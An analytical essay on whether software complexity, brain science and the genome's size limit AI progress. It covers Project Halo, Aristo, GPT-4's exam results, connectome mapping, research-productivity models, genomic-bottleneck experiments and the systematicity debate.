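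Kurzweil answered the point that scientific breakthroughs come irregularly by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very accurately. He thought unpredictable projects could add up to a predictable trend in the same way. The comparison works when there are many independent contributions. For *N* events that occur independently at a steady average rate, the typical fluctuation in their number is about 1/√*N* of the total. That is about 1% for ten thousand small improvements but a third for nine major discoveries, so the dates of those discoveries would matter a great deal. Kurzweil had good data for computer hardware, where the contributions were many and small, but much less reason to expect the same smoothness from discoveries about the mind.

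Both sides expected brain science to supply the program. Kurzweil said that researchers would first have to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and that AI developers would then borrow the methods. He was not proposing to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He and Allen disagreed about how long the research would take. Kurzweil also mentioned, almost in passing, that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". He presented brain research as a way to speed up AI work, but AI developers mostly carried on without it.

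### Project Halo and Aristo

Allen's own organisations tried to build a machine that could answer scientific questions, first by entering knowledge by hand and then by training the machine. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. His company Vulcan started Project Halo in 2002 as a step towards one. According to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, Greaves joined the project in 2005 from the US defence research agency DARPA. By 2011 he had spent years watching experts struggle to put knowledge into a computer.

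In Halo's six-month pilot, three teams encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook as formal statements that a program could reason with. The syllabus came from the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. One team had four chemists condense the 70 pages into a 35-page summary, and its engineers then wrote out about 150 laws and 65 terms. The work cost around $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 for each team. At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million to encode.

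The programs then sat an exam of 100 new questions, which specialists had also spent two weeks translating into formal logic. Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010) report in *Project Halo Update* that the programs answered between 30% and 50% correctly, which was better than Vulcan had expected and roughly what an average human candidate would get. But some of the failures were odd. For example, none of the programs could explain the difference between the 3 in HNO<sub>3</sub> and a 3 written in front of it. They had the relevant facts about chemical formulas but no procedure for comparing the two cases. Having more facts did not obviously help either, since the team whose knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others' scored slightly lower.

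Vulcan next tried to cut the cost by letting scientists enter the knowledge themselves. The resulting system, AURA, let a biologist with 20 hours of training describe a cell by drawing a diagram. Arrows marked "has part" might lead from the cell to its nucleus and its outer membrane. The software turned the drawing into rules, such as "every cell of this type has a nucleus." It also filled some gaps with guesses. If a chemist added a second water molecule to a diagram and marked it as identical to the first, AURA would treat their matching atoms as identical too.

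AURA covered about 60 pages in each of physics, chemistry and biology, or 15% to 20% of the topics on each exam. Its designers chose the kinds of knowledge that would cover about half of the exam questions. One of these was diagrams, but nobody had built that part by 2010. Gunning and colleagues, who included Greaves, left out software that would read the textbook automatically because they did not expect any automatic method to represent the knowledge accurately enough to answer the questions.

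Allen founded a separate AI institute, and in 2014 its researchers began Project Aristo, which aimed to answer questions from school science exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes how the scores changed. The scores cover only multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Year | System | Exam level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
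| 2014 | First version of Aristo | Fourth grade (ages 9–10) | Well below 50% |
| 2016 | Best system at the time | Eighth grade (ages 13–14) | 59.3% |
| 2019 | Aristo | Eighth grade | 91.6% |
| 2019 | Aristo | Twelfth grade (ages 17–18) | Over 83% |

Early versions of Aristo searched a collection of texts for the answer, measured which words tend to occur together, or reasoned over facts that software had extracted from sentences. The jump after 2016 came from language models, neural networks that learn to predict words in large amounts of text. Aristo used two of them, BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers trained them further on reading-comprehension questions from outside science and then on science questions. For each possible answer, Aristo looked up relevant sentences and gave them to the network with the question and the answer. The network scored each answer, and Aristo chose the one with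 the highest score. Going from BERT to RoBERTa required almost no new design, since RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on much more text.

The researchers ran several checks to see whether Aristo was relying on shortcuts. A retrained model that was not shown the questions could pick the right answer only 38% of the time. Aristo averaged 93.3% on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project started. When the researchers added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, scores fell by about ten points.

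Clark and colleagues also had to run experiments after building Aristo to find out what else it could do. In made-up puzzles, it handled the word "not" correctly 94% of the time without special training. It got 6% on a simple counting task, which is worse than guessing. Under McCarthy's premise, designers would have had to program the ability to handle "not", so they would have known why their program had it.

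Aristo's eighth-grade result covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the exam. Halo's pilot set harder questions and also asked for explanations, so Aristo did not show that training worked better than hand-coding on Halo's own task. GPT-4's results later did. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) says that the model scored 4 out of 5 on the AP chemistry exam and 5 in biology, including the written sections, with no training aimed specifically at those exams. Twelve years after Allen and Greaves's essay, a general-purpose model could do what Vulcan had paid experts to attempt page by page. Its developers had also followed the order that Allen and Greaves attributed to children, with broad training first and more specific training later.

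These results count heavily against the idea that building AI from scratch needs a prior science of cognition. The idea of a neural network did come from simplified neurons, and some networks for recognising images drew on studies of the visual cortex, but borrowing a few ideas is much easier than explaining cognition. Nobody needed to know how people understand chemistry to train GPT-4, because the network could learn from a large body of text that people had written, without anyone examining the brains that produced it.

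Someone could still argue that matching people at everything will take more brain science than passing exams did. That position is much weaker than Allen and Greaves's, because anyone who holds it would have to explain why the remaining abilities need the science when so many others did not. Their forecast was for 2045, so it can't be checked yet, but one of their main reasons for it has failed.

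### Where understanding still lags

The software bottleneck may still be real for anyone who wants to understand or copy a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understood completely. The chip ran early home computers and game consoles, and it has about 3,500 transistors, the switches that carry out its calculations. Jonas and Kording knew every connection and could record every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, so they had better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

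In one test, modeled on how neuroscientists study brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Disabling a transistor made no difference in about 45% of cases and stopped all the games in about as many. In a smaller number of cases, it stopped just one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on a particular one of them at startup. A researcher who didn't know the chip might wrongly conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

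Other tests had similar results. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the screen's brightness, as some neurons respond to light, but they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical search for patterns across all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock, which keeps the parts in sync. But nothing in the results would have led a researcher to the chip's actual organisation, in which transistors form logic gates and the gates form larger units such as adders and registers.

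The methods might work better on a brain than on a chip, because a brain often keeps working when single cells die and its regions may specialise more than transistors do. The experiment therefore does not prove that they fail on brains, but it does show that complete data can leave the main question unanswered. This weakens the hope that better scanners alone will produce understanding.

Scanners and microscopes have become much better. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, after more than a decade of largely manual work. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a whole fruit fly brain, with about 50 million connections and 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has. AI software traced the cells through microscope images, and people corrected its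 mistakes.

The next large step came in 2025, partly from the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Allen had also founded. With Baylor College of Medicine, Princeton University and others, it mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. The map therefore combines structure with function, and Allen and Greaves had said a copy of the brain would need both.

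A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. When a team from Harvard and Google imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, in work they published in 2024, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole human brain would take

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes,

and that gives the structure only. The worm shows why structure is not enough. Its diagram does not state how strong each connection is, or in many cases whether a signal excites the next cell or quiets it. Decades after 1986, nobody could start from the diagram alone and calculate how the worm would behave.

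Training may supply some of the information that a wiring map leaves out. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a neural network with the same wiring as part of the fly's visual system. They did not know the strengths of the connections or the properties of the cells, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion. The simulated cells then behaved much like real fly neurons had in experiments by many other laboratories. It helped a good deal that the researchers already knew that this part of the brain detects motion. Nobody could name the task so precisely for most of the human cortex. Still, this method can copy a piece of brain with only part of the functional knowledge that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

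AI systems are hard to explain too. A developer can read every parameter of a trained model, record every unit and repeat an experiment exactly, much as Jonas and Kording could with their chip. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this access to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and followed the chain of influence from the prompt to the output. The method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those accounts covered only part of the calculation, and the researchers needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

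Their successes were often surprising. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, not the method it had actually used, which nobody had designed.

Allen and Greaves were right that a complex mind-like system is very hard to explain, even with complete access to its parts. But developers built one before anyone could explain it, so the difficulty did not delay its arrival, contrary to their argument. The difficulty matters more afterwards, when people want to know why a model made a mistake or whether they can trust it in a new situation.

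### More researchers, human or artificial

A broader version of the brake does not depend on understanding minds at all. Perhaps every field gets harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries, including the engineering of AI. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treated progress as a product:

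growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher.

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found this in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole, where research productivity fell by about half every 13 years.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Chip density had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or some 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Kurzweil treated the hardware trend as a model of dependable exponential progress, and Allen and Greaves doubted that software could match it. Yet hardware had its own complexity brake throughout, and the industry kept the trend going by hiring more researchers.

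So a brake and an exponential trend can exist together, as long as the research effort grows fast enough. A simple version of the model that Bloom and colleagues used shows how fast that is. Let *A* be the level of technology, *S* the number of researchers and *k* a constant. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S* × *A*<sup>−β</sup>,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To hold the growth rate steady at *g*, *S* has to grow at β × *g*. An 18-fold increase between 1971 and 2014 is about 6.7% a year, so for chips β is 6.7 / 35, or about 0.2. For the whole US economy, the figure that Bloom and colleagues estimate is about 3, a far stronger brake.

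If the number of researchers stays fixed, progress slows but doesn't stop. Over a long period, *A* grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.2, *A* grows with the fifth power of time, so twenty years of research produce 32 times as much progress as ten. If β is 3, *A* grows with the cube root of time, so doubling the time produces only about 26% more progress. Turning Allen and Greaves's brake into a forecast would require a value for β, which nobody has measured for brain science.

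AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than universities can. Suppose AI systems do the chip research, and a chip with twice the density can run twice as many of them. Then *S* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup>. If β is below 1, as it was for chips, progress speeds up even though research gets harder as *A* rises. If β is above 1, progress still slows down, unless people also build many more chips to run AI researchers.

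This calculation assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one and that research needs only thinking, and neither assumption is safe. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software suggested that more AI output is worth little without more of the human work that follows it. Brain science has its own slow steps, because somebody has to prepare the tissue, run the microscopes and keep the animals alive for as long as an experiment takes. AI has removed much of the labour of tracing neurons, which is a large part of why the fly map was possible, but a thousand more AI researchers would still have to wait for the same microscopes. AI developers run most of their experiments on computers, so their comparable limit is how much compute they can get.

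## How much design does the genome show that a brain needs?

Kurzweil cited the human genome as evidence when he told Lanier that a short design can produce a brain. A human brain grows from a fertilised egg, and the egg's genome, its full set of DNA, would fit on a memory stick. If the genome contains the brain's design, that design must also be small, and matching it would not require trillions of lines of code.

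### The size of the genome

DNA is a long chain of base pairs. Each pair can be any of four letters, so recording it takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, which comes to

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome with a complete list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so listing the target of each one takes

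10<sup>14</sup> × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is some 600,000 times the size of the genome, and it leaves out how strong each synapse is. The genome therefore can't contain a full wiring diagram and must instead contain rules for growing the wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size.

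Kurzweil thought most of the genome's 775 megabytes was redundant, because some sequences repeat hundreds of thousands of times. In 2001, he put the useful part at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, gave 30 to 100 million bytes. By 2010 his figure was 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, the brain's half comes to a million lines of code.

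The reduction can't be lossless compression, as he described it, because the repeated sequences have picked up differences over time and a lossless method has to record them all. In practice, good compression programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth. Getting down to 50 million bytes means discarding most of the sequence as useless, which is a judgement about biology. That judgement may be roughly correct, since comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves about a tenth of the human genome, or some 78 megabytes. The half share assigned to the brain is a guess. These problems matter little to the argument, though, because a trillion lines of code at 25 bytes each would take 25 terabytes, about 32,000 times as much as the whole uncompressed genome.

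Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1998. He thought an insect's genome, with a few hundred million bits, was large enough to specify every connection among its 100,000 or so neurons. Humans have a million times as many neurons, but their genome has only a few billion bits. The recent map of the fruit fly brain suggests that he slightly overestimated how much an insect's genome can specify. Identifying one of the fly's 139,255 neurons takes about 17 bits, so a list of its 50 million connections needs about 850 million bits, and the fly's genome holds around 300 million. (The list would be shorter if it counted several connections between the same two neurons as one.) The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is more clearly large enough. A table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million.

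### Myers's objection

In August 2010, the press reported on a talk in which Kurzweil supposedly said that people would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the genome argument "utterly false". He described DNA as a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He argued that the brain emerges during development as billions of cells, each with its own history, act on one another. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote, and the program is the development of the whole organism.

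One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. He said that Kurzweil would reduce it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists had to work out what it does by experiment, changing one protein and measuring the effect on others. Myers seems to have got the 12 bytes by counting one byte for each amino acid and dividing by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million. That figure is unfair to Kurzweil, because his saving came from repeated sequences and would not apply equally to every gene. At 2 bits per base pair, the instructions for RHEB take 138 bytes.

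The larger point, that nobody can read a protein's role in the brain from its sequence alone, doesn't depend on that number. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. That year, the AI system AlphaFold largely solved how to predict a single protein's shape, which Myers had listed as a first step, but shape alone does not reveal all of a protein's effects.

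Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding DNA. He had cited the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He also pointed out that the brain's structure is repetitive, as he did again in his reply to Allen a year later. For example, the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

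Myers (2010) was not satisfied. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, he argued that the amount of information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later events add more. In his analogy, counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information it takes to make operating systems and computer games. He also denied that the brain's modules are interchangeable copies. He said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify the differences.

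The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For instance, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He thought Kurzweil might have a point about the regions for early vision, where neurons form a fairly regular grid, but not about those for abstract thought.

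### What the genome's size limits

Information theory offers a way to separate what Kurzweil got right from what he didn't. The description length of an object is the size of the shortest instructions from which a given decoder can rebuild it. If a decoder *D* turns a program *p* into an object *x*, then

*K*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = the length of the shortest *p* for which *D*(*p*) = *x*.

The description length of *x* relative to a decoder is the length of the shortest program from which the decoder can produce *x*, so any program *p* that works sets an upper limit. Here *x* is a working human brain, *p* is the genome, and the decoder is the egg cell together with the mother's body and the world the child grows up in. The genome is 775 megabytes, so a working brain's description length relative to that decoder is at most 775 megabytes.

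A computer is a different decoder. It could use the same description only with an additional program that makes it behave like the cell and its surroundings, so

*K*<sub>computer</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>cell</sub>(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the additional program. Kurzweil's argument needs *c* to be modest. Myers was in effect saying that it is enormous, since a programmer would have to simulate all of development.

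*c* is plausibly modest when measured in bits. The genome describes the proteins that read it, so much of the cell's machinery is already in the 775 megabytes, and the laws of chemistry are general, with nothing specific to brains. But nobody knows how to write such a simulation, and running it would take an enormous amount of computing, so *c* remains unmeasured. An AI developer doesn't have to simulate a cell, though, and a program designed for computers from the start might be shorter or longer than the genome.

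The environment can add to the design only what it contains. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice whose burrows differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of the other species still grow up to dig the burrows of their biological parents. They needed their environment to survive, but the plan of the burrow didn't come from it. Novella's example of the visual cortex is similar, because almost any ordinary scene is enough for it to develop. Language is different, since a child gets a huge amount of specific information from other people. But an AI system can get that information from people too, so the programmer doesn't have to supply it in code.

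This also weakens the Intel comparison. The transistor count doesn't indicate the size of the games, because programmers write the games separately and load them from outside. Myers's comparison refutes the claim that the genome limits what an adult knows, but Kurzweil made a narrower claim, about the brain before it learns.

The uniqueness of each neuron is less of a problem than Myers supposed. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, and both have working brains, although their neurons don't branch in exactly the same way. So a working brain can't depend on one exact arrangement. A computer can imitate any variety that comes from chance with a random number generator, which takes one line of code, and the system would acquire any that comes from experience as it learns.

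Kurzweil's limit therefore holds, but only for the length of a description that the cell can use. The limit is also loose. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human genome, but it presumably doesn't contain 40 times as much brain design.

### Why a short program can be hard to find

There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> different programs of *n* bits. Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes for the brain is 200 million bits, which allows about 10<sup>60,000,000</sup> programs, far too many to find the right one by trying them all. Typing a program of this size is easy by comparison. OpenAI's coding agents wrote about a million lines in five months, but the engineers in charge knew what the code should do.

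Evolution made small changes to genomes and kept the ones that helped, without trying every possible genome. This still took hundreds of millions of years and, in Zador's phrase, "countless quadrillions of individuals". Each test lasted an animal's lifetime and influenced the next generation mainly through how many offspring the animal had. Engineers have faster methods, such as backpropagation, which get far more guidance from each test. But we can't estimate from the genome's length how much faster these methods can find a comparable design.

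Description length also doesn't measure the work of carrying out the instructions. One of Zador's examples of a short wiring rule is to take the rules of Go and pick whichever network plays it best. This wiring rule fits in a sentence, but following it takes a great deal of computing. Similarly, the genome's instructions for a brain take nine months of pregnancy and many years of childhood to carry out.

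A short rule may also not be visible in the finished wiring. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) looked for statistical regularities, including small recurring patterns of connection, in maps of real nervous systems. For the brain of a fruit fly larva, with 2,952 neurons and 110,140 connections, the best description it found was 149,521 bits shorter than one that treats the connections as random. The random description takes about 850,000 bits, so the saving is only about 18%. A much shorter description might exist, but it doesn't have to, because a fly's genome has ample room for a full list of the connections.

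The human genome does not have that room, so the human brain must be wired by rules, but researchers have trouble working them out. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* describes the findings on local wiring in the cortex as mixed and controversial. One difficulty is that a synapse is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, while a neuron's branches can run for centimetres. *Coming up short* found that models built on simple wiring rules fail to capture the brain's long-range connections accurately. The genome argument therefore does not answer Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, which concerns how hard a brain is to understand.

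### Innate structure or learning?

Moravec and Zador drew opposite conclusions from the small size of the genome. Moravec concluded that most of a human brain's content is learned. He pictured the newborn brain as regular blocks of tissue that lose neurons as the child learns skills, "like featureless marble blocks chiseled into individual sculptures". He compared this to the robot programs of the 1990s, which had also come to learn most of their content.

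Zador concluded that evolution had packed a lot of innate structure into a little code. He called the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and thought it might be an advantage. A genome too small to store every detail can keep only general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

Zador's evidence for innate structure comes from young animals. A colt can walk within hours, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. They have no time to learn these skills from scratch. People learn for longer than almost any other animal, but Zador doubted that a general learning method could explain children's abilities either. One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for about a year to collect as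 many.

He did not claim that animals learn little. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular spot. The cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The rat learns what each map contains and makes a new one when it enters a new place.

The size of the genome doesn't settle which of them is right. The genome is too small to supply most of the 460 terabytes, but the rest could come from repetition or chance as well as learning. Moravec needed separate evidence that learning supplies the rest, just as Zador needed the examples of colts and spiders to show that the genome's few hundred megabytes hold useful skills. The two positions are also closer than they look. In a 1988 book that Zador quotes, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion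 years of experience".

Zador's argument implies that training an AI has to supply both what an animal learns in its lifetime and what evolution provides before birth. This is consistent with language models training on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million before about age thirteen. But in 2019 Zador also thought that larger versions of existing systems probably would not reach the intelligence of a mouse, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. He said AI was no match for a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but training on far more data later made up for much of the missing innate structure in those areas. Physical skills have come more slowly, as he would have expected. Whether people need innate knowledge of particular subjects is a separate debate in cognitive science.

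### Experiments with artificial genomes

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues also tested whether a small artificial genome could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a larger network, the p-network, to do a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one, the g-network, to act as the genome.

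Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, and running it on every pair produces all the p-network's connections. For the digit-recognition task, each label was ten bits long and the p-network had 636,010 parameters. The g-networks (one for each set of connections, plus one for the neurons' individual settings) had 1,973 parameters in total, 322 times fewer.

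Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two together in a loop:

1. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-networks to reproduce the p-network's new connection strengths.
3. Use the g-networks to generate a fresh p-network, and start again from there.

They repeated this 500 times for the digits and then measured how well a freshly generated p-network did with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
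|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing scores 10% on all of these. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the digit score fell to 10%, so the g-networks had captured a specific arrangement of connections, not just a suitable mix of strong and weak ones. In the video game BeamRider, a p-network played almost as well as a fully trained network even after about 3,500-fold compression. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, ran well from the start, but with only 4.9-fold compression.

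The bottleneck had mixed effects on learning. Networks that started from the compressed photograph code scored higher at first but then learned no faster than others. Networks that started from the digit code were slightly slower to learn a new task, sorting pictures of clothes. The photograph code helped with reading house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network did. In the running task, ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled or slid along on their backs. Animals with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity.

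These experiments show that a large network can have a much shorter description and still work immediately, but they are less convincing as a model of the brain. The brain needs a compression of around 600,000-fold, about 170 times the best achieved in these experiments. Larger networks may compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. Shuvaev and colleagues also counted only the parameters of the g-networks. They chose the layout of the p-network themselves, including the arrangement of layers that suits it to images, so part of the design is in the decoder. Their artificial genome also learns directly from what each trained network has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that real genomes don't do this, so the experiments provide little evidence about how long evolution needs to find a good code.

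Other groups have changed some of these conditions. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes 2022 work in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement without training. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), Fehrman, Morra and Naumann also used evolution instead of backpropagation. They evolved a small generator that wires a simulated animal's nervous system at every age, as new neurons appear and old ones move. The animal had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. Generators evolved at only the youngest or the oldest stage usually failed at other ages. Those evolved at just three stages mostly worked at the ages in between too, though less steadily when the task was to find the light.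 The researchers fixed in advance when each neuron appears and where it sits, so again the decoder contains some of the design.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, studied how the size of the code grows as the task gets harder. Their network reads a stream of zeros and ones and must determine whether the last few digits contain an odd or even number of ones. It handles longer stretches by adding copies of a module. With 80 neurons in each module, ordinary training has to set 80² = 6,400 new connection strengths for every module added. A small generator can supply them all while staying nearly the same size. The generated connections were also simpler. They could be rebuilt with 90% accuracy from two to six basic patterns, whereas directly trained connections needed more than 25.

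However, the generators were less reliable to train. Depending on their random starting values, some began to solve the task quickly while others stalled for a time. Ordinary networks were much less sensitive to their starting values. The task is far too simple to reveal much about brains, but the result is a small example of how a shorter description can take more luck to find.

### Training code and learned parameters

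A language model resembles Kurzweil's picture of the brain in one respect, since a short program and a lot of experience produce a very large system. Nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot, has around 8,000 lines of code, or about 320 kilobytes at 40 characters a line. Its 561 million parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly 3,500 times as much as the code. The code is about one-eightieth of the 25 million bytes Kurzweil allowed for the brain.

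The ratio means little, because it depends on how large a network someone chooses to train. In the 200-line *microgpt*, the code takes perhaps 10 kilobytes and the 4,192 parameters take 17 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the two are similar in size. But changing the network's width from 16 to 1,600 and its number of layers from 1 to 48 would add only three characters to the code and raise the number of parameters to about 1.5 billion, although training it with this script would be impractically slow. The program doesn't have to grow with the network, just as the rule for wiring a grid doesn't have to grow with the grid.

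This supports Kurzweil against the assumption that a system with billions of parts needs billions of lines of code, but it doesn't show that the whole design of a mind fits into a few hundred kilobytes. The code also needs data and a decoder, which includes Python and the software under it. Nanochat trains on about 24 gigabytes of text, far more than its parameters could store word for word. People wrote most of that text, so it already contains much of what human brains and cultures have worked out, and nothing like it existed when the first human brains evolved.

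A newborn brain can also do far more than an untrained network. If Zador is right about innate structure, the genome corresponds to the training code plus some of what a network learns from its data. The training code is then small partly because the training text contains some of the design.

The code's history also shows why its length is a poor guide to the effort behind it. Karpathy describes *microgpt* as the result of several earlier projects and "a decade-long obsession" with reducing language models to their essentials. He could do that only because other researchers had already spent decades learning which methods work.

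## Does intelligence need a particular cognitive architecture?

Zador argued that evolution gives animals much innate structure. Some critics of the hardware forecasts had already made a similar claim about machines. They thought a mind needs a particular cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed organisation of parts, forms of representation and ways for the parts to work together. If they were right, a computer with the wrong architecture would not become intelligent by running faster.

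In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, wrote that speed is "just one necessary condition, proper structure of intelligent machines is the other". By structure, he meant such things as ways to represent complicated knowledge, time and space. He gave the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose leaders had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would make, but had little to show for it. He didn't expect simulated neurons to help soon, because researchers could simulate a few accurately or many crudely, and he thought the crude ones could not do the same job.

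Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet it can't match human intelligence. By his estimate, AI researchers had worked with machines a hundred million times weaker than a human brain. He accepted that structure mattered too. He told another commenter that more specialised designs seemed much better than neural networks for controlling robots. But he expected engineers to find good structures by trial and error, as evolution had.

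Neither Duch nor Moravec foresaw how capable networks of crude neurons would become. The units in today's networks are much simpler than the spiking neurons Duch had in mind, and they are the general-purpose design that Moravec considered second best.

The psychologist Steven Pinker said in *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum survey, that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". His books describe the mind as a set of specialised systems that natural selection shaped for particular problems, so he had no reason to expect processing speed alone to produce a mind.

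The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the forecasts seriously enough to assemble the Stanford panel on them in 2000, according to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. In the IEEE Spectrum survey, he said that intelligence was far more complex than believers in a singularity supposed, and he doubted that one would happen in the next couple of centuries. His research group built programs with special mechanisms for analogy, including Copycat, which solved puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?"

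The philosopher John Searle made a different objection in The New York Review of Books. He accepted every gain in computing power that Kurzweil predicted and denied only that running a program, whatever its structure, amounts to understanding.

### The argument from systematicity

Ten years before Duch's comment, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in detail that neural networks have the wrong structure. Their argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) starts from the fact that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property of thought and language systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but no native speaker does.

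They explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can combine the parts in one order can combine them in the other. Neural networks of the 1980s did not obviously have such parts. A network might use one unit for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated unit for "John as the one who is loved". Training it on the first sentence would teach it nothing about the second. It could learn both sentences, but nothing in its design would explain why people who know one always know the other.

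Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed one exception. Someone could use neural units to build a system that manipulates symbols, just as engineers use transistors to build one. In that case, they said, the symbol system would be the mind's architecture and the network would only implement it.

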